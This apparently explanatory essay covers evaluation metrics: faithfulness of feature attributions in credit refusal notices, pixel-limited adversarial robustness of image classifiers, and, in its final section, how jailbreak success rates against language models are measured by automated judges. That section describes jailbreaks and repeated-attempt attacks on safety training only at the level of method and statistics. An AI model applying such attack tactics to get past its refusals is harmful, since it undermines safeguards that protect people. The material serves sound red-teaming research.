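Shanklin and colleagues asked why metrics with the same name disagree. They divided each metric into three parts: the altered inputs that the evaluator compares with the original, the rule for judging the model's response, and the method for combining the judgements into one number.

| Metric | Altered inputs | Good result | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
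| Sufficiency | The applicant with only the named factors | The score stays high | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The applicant without the named factors | The score drops | None needed, as there is one comparison |
| Infidelity | Many altered versions of the applicant | The predicted change matches the actual one | Average of the squared errors |

They rewrote eight published metrics in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. They also proved that any two of the three metrics above can conflict. Their proof uses a model with four yes-or-no inputs and three rival explanations of one output, and each metric ranks a different explanation first.

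Shanklin and colleagues attribute this sort of disagreement to faithfulness being "incompletely specified". They reject the view that people have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, as Northpointe and ProPublica had of fairness, and the view that people agree on exactly what to measure but use instruments with different errors, like two thermometers. They argue that everyone agrees the explanation must be accurate, but that accuracy can only be judged against a definite claim, and an explanation of this kind doesn't contain one. A notice that gives "missed payment" as the reason could mean that the missed payment was enough for a refusal, or that the lender would have approved the application without it. In the example with a cut-off of 0.5, the first claim is true and the second is false.

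This account fits the example well, because the reader knows everything about that model and still can't say which reason is correct. It is less convincing as a description of the whole field. The framework admits only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's scores on altered inputs, which is why they all share one standard of accuracy. Some researchers might insist that an explanation has to match the model's internal computation, and that would be a real dispute about the concept. Shanklin and colleagues mention this view and limit their conclusion to the kinds of explanation and metric they studied.

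### What the purpose of a credit notice can settle

The setting in which an explanation is used may settle some of the choices that the concept leaves open. Shanklin and colleagues tried this approach on a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo published in 2022 and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure groups related inputs into factors that an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then uses a form of SHAP to assign each factor a share of the difference between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, and names the factors with the largest shares.

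They think the setting largely determines the reference. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, so the comparison should be with someone who only just qualified. This also helps applicants, who need to know what would have been enough rather than how they differ from the bank's best customers. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a reference, although its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every input. The argument from purpose is strong, but the regulation only partly supports it, because one of the two methods the official interpretation accepts compares the applicant with all applicants.

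The setting doesn't determine how to score factors that interact. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together add 4 points to a refusal score but add nothing separately, while a late payment adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries. Yet the applicant could remove all 4 points by fixing either the history or the card use, more than by fixing either of the named factors. If the card figure was a clerical error, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

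Ranking factors by the effect of fixing each one alone would solve that problem, but it would leave out factors that matter only in combination. In the earlier example, fixing either the missed payment or the default alone changes nothing, so the ranking would omit both, although together they account for most of the score. Shanklin and colleagues don't offer a replacement rule, but they say that a lender using the Wells Fargo ranking should justify using shares of a joint effect to decide what the applicant learns. This seems right, though a regulator could also ask for something simpler, such as a sentence telling the applicant when two factors counted only in combination.

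### When attribution does no better than guessing

Applicants are likely to read a notice as advice. If it names income, they will assume that a higher income would have helped. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large family of feature attribution methods cannot guarantee in general that this inference is correct.

The theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and the average output over the reference data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had on its own. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, another popular method.

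The user wants to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour close to the applicant's actual data, for example that a slightly higher income would lower the refusal score, or that it would raise it. Call the probability of recognising the first claim when it is true the specificity, and the probability of recognising the second when it is true the sensitivity. Both are worst-case figures, taken over all models that fit the claim. Then, for any way of deciding from the attribution alone,

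specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit.

To see why, suppose two models use income as their only input. Both give a refusal score of 0.5 to an applicant earning $30,000, and both have an average score of 0.4 over the reference data. As income rises from $25,000 to $35,000, the refusal score falls in one model and rises in the other. Because the method is complete, it must give income an attribution of 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 in both models, so the attribution can't show whether a raise would help. One can always construct such a pair by adjusting each model's scores for people outside that income range until the averages match.

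The construction assumes that the input varies continuously around the applicant's value and that some of the reference data lie outside the range the user cares about. It also assumes that the family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line segments outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't, and SHAP describes those correctly. A lender could also avoid part of the result by building a model in which a higher income can never raise the refusal score. The direction of income's effect would then be known in advance, but the attribution still wouldn't show whether a small raise makes any difference.

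Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst-case theorem doesn't prove that SHAP usually fails. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight public data sets, five of tables (including one about credit approval) and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as its gradient, sometimes did much better on tables, but no method was reliable across all the experiments. The experiments covered only neural networks, so they are weaker evidence about the other kinds of model that lenders use.

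Bilodeau and colleagues advise defining the end task first and then testing for it directly. A lender that wants to tell applicants whether a higher income would have helped can run the application through the model again with higher incomes. The researchers calculate that, for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in an input moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, but checking a few factors for one applicant takes little compute.

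The theorem weakens the educational purpose of American credit notices, because an applicant can't safely treat a reason that comes from SHAP as advice. It doesn't make the notices unlawful, since they don't have to state how a factor affected the decision or what the applicant should do about it.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated and several different models fit the data about equally well, no ranking of the inputs by importance can be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next and free of ties. If income and rent carry much the same information, one version of a model may rely on income and the next on rent, so a faithful ranking has to change. Averaging over many versions makes the ranking stable but leaves the two inputs tied. For a credit notice, faithfulness fairly clearly matters most, because applicants are entitled to the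 reasons behind the model used to refuse them. Two similar applicants may therefore get different reasons a month apart if the lender retrained its model in between.

### How well the metrics agree in practice

Theorems and small examples show that metrics can conflict, not how often they do. Recent measurements give a mixed picture.

In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) proposed a new metric based on the idea that a good explanation should let someone rebuild the model's predictions. Using 13 real tabular data sets and four types of model, they turned the explanation for each input into a curve showing the effect of every value, added up the curves and checked how closely the sum matched the model on new data. SHAP scored 0.80, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than always predicting the average. LIME, the tool that Singh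 and colleagues had used, scored 0.54. The new metric agreed closely with one of the five established metrics they compared it with, but not with all five.

Disagreement between two metrics doesn't show which one is wrong, so Selbæk and Hammer also damaged the explanations on purpose. When they shuffled the values along each curve, so that a high income might get the effect of a low one, SHAP's score on their metric fell from 0.80 to −0.42. The infidelity metric failed this test. Two other metrics, which favour simple explanations, gave higher scores to damaged explanations than to intact ones. This is less worrying because those metrics were never meant to measure faithfulness, and a simple explanation can easily be wrong. Selbæk and Hammer's metric scores the explanations for a whole data set at once, so a good score doesn't guarantee that any one applicant got the right reasons.

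*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 explanation methods on models that read documents such as forms and receipts. Sufficiency correlated strongly with several other faithfulness metrics, including one that works much like comprehensiveness. Neither infidelity nor a metric called monotonicity correlated with any of these. Infidelity gave nearly the same score to almost every method, so it barely distinguished between them.

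These results suggest that sufficiency and comprehensiveness often rank the same explanation methods best on average. That would help a bank choose software, but it is less reassuring for someone refused a loan, because two metrics can agree across thousands of cases and still disagree about a single case in which two factors interact.

Another approach is to test explanation methods on models whose workings are known. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, built a collection of small models, including one that follows an "or" rule, and specified the scores that a good explanation should give for many of them. They point out that without a known answer, no metric shows unambiguously how good an attribution is. The tests are useful for catching software errors, and revealed a discrepancy in a popular library. But someone still had to decide which scores are right for an "or" rule,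 and the example of the missed payment and the default shows that knowing the rule doesn't settle that.

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of the 25, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One recalled a bankruptcy that counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. That interviewee would have trusted the model's prediction given the first explanation but not the second, so it mattered which one was faithful.

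The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples were small and the study is nearly five years old, so the percentages may no longer hold. Practitioners today have more metrics, but the newer studies show that they would still have to choose among them.

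### The Dun & Bradstreet Austria ruling

Under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, a person subject to certain automated decisions has a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which assesses people's credit. A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of the company's automated assessment, and the customer wanted to know how the company had reached it.

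The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data, in a concise and intelligible form. Handing over a complex formula would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step in the calculation. The ruling therefore requires the explanation to be both faithful and understandable, the same pair of requirements that NIST cited in its 2021 draft. The Court also suggested one way to meet them, which is to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. (The AI Act contains separate transparency duties.)

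This suggestion is closer to the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues than to an American list of reasons. For the made-up applicant with the missed payment, the default and the full credit cards, it would produce a different explanation at each cut-off. At 0.7, the lender could say that lower card balances would have led to approval. At 0.5, no single change would have been enough, and an accurate explanation would have to name both the missed payment and the default as obstacles to approval. An American lender could send the same three factors in both cases.

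The Court said only that such information could be sufficient. Its suggestion is not a metric, because the Court did not specify which data to vary, by how much or in what combinations. A company could therefore choose changes that are easy to describe but useless to the applicant, such as being ten years older.

Dun & Bradstreet Austria had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court handling the case, which then weighs the company's interests against the applicant's and decides how much the applicant may see. An official or a judge may therefore be the only outsider able to compare the explanation with the method. They could rerun the application with lower card balances to check a claim that this would have changed the result, but they would need a working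 copy of the model, not just a description.

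## Altered images: how large a change a robust classifier must withstand

Evaluators test an explanation by altering the applicant's data and seeing how the model's score changes. Testers of adversarial robustness also alter the input, but they look for a change that makes the model fail. They may try only the changes in the perturbation set. For image classifiers, the most widely studied set limits how much each pixel may change, regardless of what a person would see in the altered picture.

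### Robust accuracy

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each number runs from 0 to 255. Let x be such a list, y the correct label, f(x) the classifier's answer and δ a list of changes to the numbers. Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which

f(x + δ) = y for every δ with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Here max |δᵢ| is the largest change to any single number, and ε (epsilon) is the limit on it. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8/255 lets each one rise or fall by up to 8 of the original 255 steps, about 3% of the range. A red value of 100 can become anything from 92 to 108. An attacker may change all the numbers at once, and the image counts as a failure if any one attack succeeds.

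CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary classifier that labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0% at 8/255.

Such small changes can change a classifier's answer because their effects add up. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the total is above 0. Moving every number by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the total can reduce it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, so an image with a total of 0.9 would no longer be classified as a cat.

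Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation for real networks. They started from random noise and generated images that an ordinary network confidently assigned to one class. These images varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 directions, while real photographs of a class varied in only 10 to 20. The region that the network labels "cat" therefore extends in almost every direction through the space of possible images, and any picture of a dog is close to it.

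### Why researchers limit the pixels

Ideally, a classifier would give every altered image the label that people would give it. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) write this condition as f(x + δ) = O(x + δ), where x is the original image, δ is the change, and O is an "oracle", in practice a panel of people. The condition is hard to use because somebody would have to look at each altered image. A limit on pixel changes makes the panel unnecessary if no change within the limit can alter what people see, because the correct label is then still the original label, y.

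*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced the leaderboard, states that researchers chose the usual limits with this aim. A pixel limit also works for any image task and is quick to compute. But *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) points out that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness. Robust accuracy compares the classifier's answer for the altered image with the label of the original, even if that label no longer fits.

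### Harmless changes outside the limit

Shifting a picture of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. Each pixel changes by 255 steps, where the limit allows 8, yet a person would hardly notice the difference.

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. They tried 775 combinations on each image and counted the classifier as wrong if it misclassified any of the resulting versions. Accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Training a model to withstand pixel changes did not make it withstand rotations. Thirty degrees is large for a "small" rotation, but people can still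 recognise a truck at that angle.

Raising the limit to include such changes doesn't solve the problem. Muthukumar and colleagues altered a photograph of a rose hip in four ways, each with a largest change of 240 steps out of 255. The fruit was still recognisable after they added noise, blurred the picture or changed the strength of its colours. The fourth change turned it into a picture of something else, and any limit that allows the first three changes also allows this one.

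### Changes inside the limit that alter what people see

Tramèr and colleagues looked for changes within the allowed limit that alter the label people give an image but not the model's answer. They used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, for which researchers commonly allowed changes of 0.3 or 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. A limit of 0.5 would be meaningless, because changes of that size can turn every digit into the same grey square. The team made some images with a program that altered a digit to look more like a similar example of another digit, and one of the researchers made others by hand in an image editor.

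Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a label as changed if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new one.

| Limit | How the researchers made the images | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| 0.3 | By hand | 26% |
| 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| 0.4 | By hand | 88% |

The new labels can't be due to careless participants, because all of them agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits.

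Models trained for robustness did worse on these images than an undefended one. On the 21 program-made images with a new label at 0.3, the undefended model agreed with people a third of the time, while a model trained to withstand changes of that size never did. Another model came with a mathematical proof that it keeps the original label on at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. It agreed with people on 63% of the program-made images at that limit (the paper's introduction gives 60%) and on 12% of the handmade ones, about as often as someone guessing among ten digits. The proof is correct, but it also covers changes that turn a 3 into a 5, where keeping the original label is a mistake.

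Tramèr and colleagues also showed that no limit avoids the problem. Suppose the smallest change that turns a particular 3 into another digit has size 0.3, and a slight rotation of the same 3 has size 0.8. A model that is robust only up to 0.3 may misclassify the rotated 3, while one that is robust up to 0.8 must label a picture "3" even though people read it as another digit. One of these mistakes is always possible if the measure sometimes gives a larger size to a change that preserves the digit than to one that alters it.

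They proved that a measure without this flaw would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under such a measure, each image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. Anyone could then label a new image correctly by copying the label of the nearest known example, so the measure would already contain the human judgement it was supposed to replace.

The human study is weaker evidence about photographs, because its limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are about ten times as large as the usual limit for photographs, 8/255. It shows that a limit can be too large, but it doesn't show that 8/255 is too large.

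### How well people label attacked photographs

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested the usual limit on the size of changes to CIFAR-10 images. Their best model had a robust accuracy of 73.71%, so it failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of those images.

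The three people gave the original label for about 64% of the difficult images on average, or 1,675 images. Adding the 7,371 images that the model had got right gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46%. The same calculation for GPT-4, which was right on 44% of the difficult images, gives 85.31%. The human figure fits the team's separate forecast, extrapolated from many training runs, that robust accuracy would level off at about 90% even with unlimited computing power.

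The researchers counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one rater did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the attack had produced what looked like an object of another class, and most raters made the same mistake as the model. Without the invalid images, the model's score rises to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

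These estimates are rough. The only raters besides GPT-4 were three members of the team. They also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original photographs, which are very small, so some of the 727 images may have been unclear before the attack. On the other hand, the calculation assumes that people would label all of the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, which makes the ceiling look higher. The ceiling doesn't measure human robustness either, because the attack searched for changes that fool the model rather than a person.

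Some other evidence suggests that changes of up to 8/255 can mislead people. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) describes showing a lecture audience two attacked images within this limit, with a short list of possible labels. The audience mostly took a house for a road and the sea for a mountain, as the model had. Two images are only anecdotal evidence, and a short list of labels makes mistakes easier.

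A change can be visible without altering the label. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares a typical attack at 8/255 with cropping two pixels off a picture and resizing it, and notes that some of the changes are visible on close inspection. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) uses 8/255 as its example of a "highly perturbed" image in a survey of 330 people.

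### Measured and certified robustness

Even with the perturbation set fixed, testers usually cannot calculate robust accuracy exactly. Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Testers instead run programs that search for a harmful change to each image. An image counts as a success if no program finds one, although a better program might have. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a weak search can make a model look more robust than it is.

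A certified figure is a lower bound, because it counts only images for which someone has proved that no allowed change can cause an error. The proof is easy for the simple cat classifier above. An image with a total of 2 still has at least 1.04 after the worst allowed change, so no attack can succeed. For large networks, the available proofs often greatly underestimate robustness. RobustBench lists both figures for one CIFAR-10 model, 32.24% certified and 32.64% measured, so its true robust accuracy lies between them. But that model labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly.

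Tests can make a defence look much more robust than it is. Many early defences made harmful changes harder for the usual tests to find, but the classifier could still be fooled by them. According to *MUTEN* (2021), 7 of the 9 papers on defences at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 relied on this effect. RobustBench lists four defences whose robust accuracy turned out to be below 1.5%.

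The leaderboard now runs the same four automated attacks on every model, excludes some designs that mainly obstruct the tests, and publishes a lower figure when someone finds one. Scores are still not final. The MeanSparse model scored 75.28% on CIFAR-10 in the standard test, which would have put it first, but a stronger test cut this to 73.10%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a July comparison of 186 robust models, still gives the higher figure.

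Testers can also make a model look too weak. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) re-examined a defence that Fort had helped to design. An earlier version had put the defence's robust accuracy near zero, but Fort found that an error in the code had allowed changes of up to 160/255, twenty times the limit. With the error corrected, robust accuracy still fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Fort reported a preliminary figure above 20% on CIFAR-100 for a stronger version of the defence. The first test was invalid, but the defence was still much weaker than its designers had thought.

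The best scores on the main image tests are as follows. The two CIFAR figures come from RobustBench. The ImageNet figure comes from *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) and is for the best of four leading models on a sample of 1,000 images.

| Data set | Limit | Robust accuracy | Same model's accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|
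| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.3% | 79.7% |

Bartoldson and colleagues hold the CIFAR-10 record with their 2024 model. A well-known model from 2018 scores 44.04%, so the field has made progress, though slowly. But Bunzel found that robust models on ImageNet were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models with the same architecture.

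### Does the standard metric survive the human studies?

The pixel limit is exact, so anyone can check whether a change is allowed, laboratories can compare their models on the same terms, and mathematicians can prove things about it. A panel of people offers none of these advantages. Croce and colleagues say that robustness to small pixel changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness in general.

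The results of Bartoldson and colleagues mostly support this defence. Of the model's 2,629 failures, 1,902 were on images that still counted as valid, so at least 72% of the shortfall seems to be due to the model rather than to invalid images. The gap between the model and people is also about 17 percentage points whether or not the invalid images are included, so a low score is a reliable sign of a problem.

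High scores are harder to interpret. A perfect score would be undesirable, because the model would have to give the original label to pictures that people see as something else. The two leading models are 0.6 percentage points apart, which means little when more than 7% of the attacked images have doubtful labels. To remove those images, evaluators would need people to check a new set for each model, because an attack alters the pictures differently each time.

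Reznik and colleagues tested whether a robust model classifies images as people do. They used an image generator to produce 1,008 pictures on which two robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, such as a picture that one labelled "lion" and the other "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture. A person's choice matched the majority of the other participants about 86% of the time, but matched each of the four models tested only 49% to 51% of the time.

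The average for the four models had to be 50%, because when two models give opposite answers, exactly one of them matches the person. One model could still have matched people most of the time, but none did. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that the researchers had not used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, whereas two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often, although 17 models are too few to rule out a modest link. The pictures were not small alterations of photographs, so no model failed the standard test. But a buyer shouldn't infer from a high score on that test that a model will classify unfamiliar pictures as a person would.

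Muthukumar and colleagues propose a different perturbation set, based on how far a change moves an image towards nearby training images of other classes. By this measure, blur is a small change and replacing the object is a large one. Testers can still use the usual attack programs after adapting them. The measure still depends on people's labels for the training images, and on how well those images cover the ways one object can turn into another. Other researchers have trained networks on people's ratings of how similar two pictures look, but attackers can fool those networks too.

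## Attacks on language models: who decides that one succeeded

A tester of image classifiers can count failures automatically, because a small enough change to a picture is supposed to leave its label correct. A language model's written reply to a request has no such label. Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a violent crime, and a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply anyway.

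Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain why nobody has found a useful perturbation set for jailbreaks. A model should never help with a violent crime, however the user words the request. A jailbreak therefore has no original text to stay close to, whereas an image attack starts from an original picture, so researchers almost always allow any input. Some inputs clearly shouldn't count, such as asking a model to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied, but researchers haven't agreed on which ones to exclude.

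Testers report an attack success rate, the share of attempts to make a model misbehave that they count as successful. If 30 of 200 attempts succeed, the rate is 15%. All 200 outputs need a verdict, which usually comes from an automated judge, a model used in place of a person to decide whether another model's output is harmful.

### What counts as a success

The industry consortium MLCommons could not always reproduce published success rates when it built its own test. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, attribute this partly to the lack of a standard definition of success. Some studies count every response that doesn't explicitly refuse as a success, some require a real attempt to answer, and others require a response that fulfils the harmful purpose. If 100 responses consist of 60 refusals, 15 that change the subject, 15 that try to help but are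 useless, and 10 that deliver what the user wanted, the success rate is 40%, 25% or 10% under these three definitions, respectively.

The choice of requests also affects the success rate. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reviewed 160 requests that an earlier study had treated as harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Counting answers to such requests as successful attacks gives a high success rate even though the model has done little wrong.

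MLCommons scores each response on two scales from 0 to 2. "Legitimization" measures whether the response treats the harmful act as acceptable, and "enablement" measures how much it would help someone carry out the act. In nine of the eleven subjects tested, a 2 on either scale makes the response a violation; for privacy and sexual content, only enablement counts. A response that condemns a crime and then gives usable instructions is therefore a violation, while a neutral description with common background knowledge scores 1 on both scales and passes.

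### An audit of automated judges

Developers of judges usually check them against human labels and report high agreement. Schwinn and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested whether that agreement survives when the outputs come from attacks. They drew 100 requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection of 400 harmful requests, and put them to four open-weight models, which anyone can download. They used five methods, one of which was simply to ask. (The paper says four in one place but lists five.)

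People then rated the responses from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, full compliance, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and obtained another 4,272 labels through the company Labelbox, for a total of 6,642, although one passage gives 6,442. The paper also appears to swap two percentages, reporting 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%. The counts are probably right, because they add up to 6,642 and the paper states that higher ratings were rarer. If so, people considered only about 22% of the responses harmful.

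The researchers measured accuracy on 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right half the time. Four judges averaged 57% according to the text, or 53% according to a caption. A different threshold would not have helped much. On outputs from one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the judge JailJudge scored a random harmful response higher than a random harmless one only 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

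The researchers trace the errors to three differences between the text on which developers had validated the judges and the text in the audit:

- The type of attack. Some attacks distort the model's output, so that it no longer resembles the harmful text a judge has learned to recognise.
- The model tested. HarmBench's own judge was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.
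- The subject matter. Subtle propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognise than explicit violence.

Accuracy rose to 70% on the 41 requests where the judges had been most accurate. Part of that gain is automatic, because the researchers used the same labels to pick the requests and to measure accuracy. Taking a vote among the judges didn't solve the problem either, because on several requests they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

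### What "coin flip" means here

People labelled only outputs that an earlier judge, a version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, so the four judges were tested only on suspicious cases. This was a sensible use of a limited budget, since most attempts end in an obvious refusal. But suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 900 are plain refusals that any judge gets right. A judge that classifies 57% of the other 100 correctly has an overall accuracy of 95.7%.

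The comparison to a coin flip therefore applies only to a judge rechecking outputs that another judge has flagged. This is still a serious weakness, because a success rate counts only flagged outputs. But the audit can't show how many harmful outputs the first judge missed, so it is much better evidence that judges raise false alarms than that they overlook real successes.

The labellers also scored compliance, not whether the content would work, so they could rate a malicious program as harmful even if it would not run. The 22% is therefore probably higher than the share that could have helped a criminal. A stricter test would need experts because, as Rando and colleagues note, ordinary people can't easily tell whether bomb instructions would work.

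Judges have done much better in other tests. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled responses. HarmBench's judge, which was close to chance in the audit, agreed with the human labels on 88.3% of the 400 responses in the first set. That set included refusals, which are easy to judge, but the same judge also ranked third of the six on the second set, which had 330 responses and no refusals.

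The difference is most likely due to how the responses were selected. One method in the audit made up to 10,000 attempts at a single request, and people saw only the responses that a judge had flagged. Over 10,000 attempts, even a judge that is rarely wrong will wrongly flag many responses, and these end up in the sample. Neither study tested this explanation.

### From flagged outputs to a success rate

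A judge's precision is the share of the outputs it flags as harmful that are harmful, the same quantity as the positive predictive value in the COMPAS dispute. If a study reports a success rate of 80% and the judge's precision is 40%, the corrected rate is 0.80 × 0.40 = 32%. When Schwinn and colleagues applied this correction in one comparison, the attack with the highest reported rate fell to last place.

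That attack was the one with up to 10,000 attempts. Studies commonly count a request as a success if the judge flags any of the responses to it, which lets small errors accumulate. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and a model gives 100 harmless responses to each request. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm per request is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, so a tester could report a 63% success rate for a model that had done nothing harmful. In practice, a judge may repeatedly misread one model's style and never another's, so the true figure could be well below this.

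The researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If precision is 40% and errors are independent, the probability that at least one of five flagged outputs is harmful is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but doesn't restore the successes that the judge missed. Chouldechova and colleagues give a fuller formula for the case of one response per request. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags and FPR the share of harmless outputs that it flags, then on average

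reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Solving for α gives (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes how to estimate the judge's TPR and FPR from a sample labelled by both people and the judge.

The correction works only if the judge makes errors at the same rates in the sample and in the real test, and this assumption failed in the MLCommons benchmark. On 859 human-labelled responses, the benchmark's judge missed 16.4% of the violations and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the acceptable responses. At those error rates, it should have flagged at least 37.9% of the responses in the benchmark even if none was harmful, but it flagged only 18.65%. The formula therefore gives an impossible true success rate of (0.1865 − 0.379) / (0.836 − 0.379) = −42%.

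The labelled sample came from 15 requests and 12 models, while the benchmark used 264 requests and 8 models. One possible explanation is that the benchmark contained more plain refusals, which the judge handles well. Maple and colleagues warn against treating their unsafe-response rates as precise but consider the judge stable enough to compare models.

### Comparing success rates

Much of the research compares attack success rates between models or between attacks. Chouldechova and her colleagues argue that such a comparison is meaningful only if both rates estimate the same kind of quantity and are valid measurements of it.

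Chouldechova and colleagues give an example that fails the first condition. The designers of one attack reported a success rate of 89%, against 31% for an established rival. But they had counted the best of 392 responses per request for their own attack and only a single response for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified requests to an older model, Llama 2 7B, and counted the best of 50 responses. The success rate was 83%, not far below the 88% that another study had reported for the best of 17 attacks, although the two studies used different judges.

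The second condition can fail even when everyone uses the same judge. In another of their examples, two systems are equally unsafe and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The counts below, for 100 responses from each system, follow from their figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful responses flagged | 38 | 45 |
| Harmless responses flagged | 8 | 15 |
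| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

System B looks considerably less safe only because the judge flags its responses more readily. Equal accuracy hides unequal error rates here.

The choice of judge can change which of two models appears more vulnerable to an attack. In one case that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, an attack's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT.

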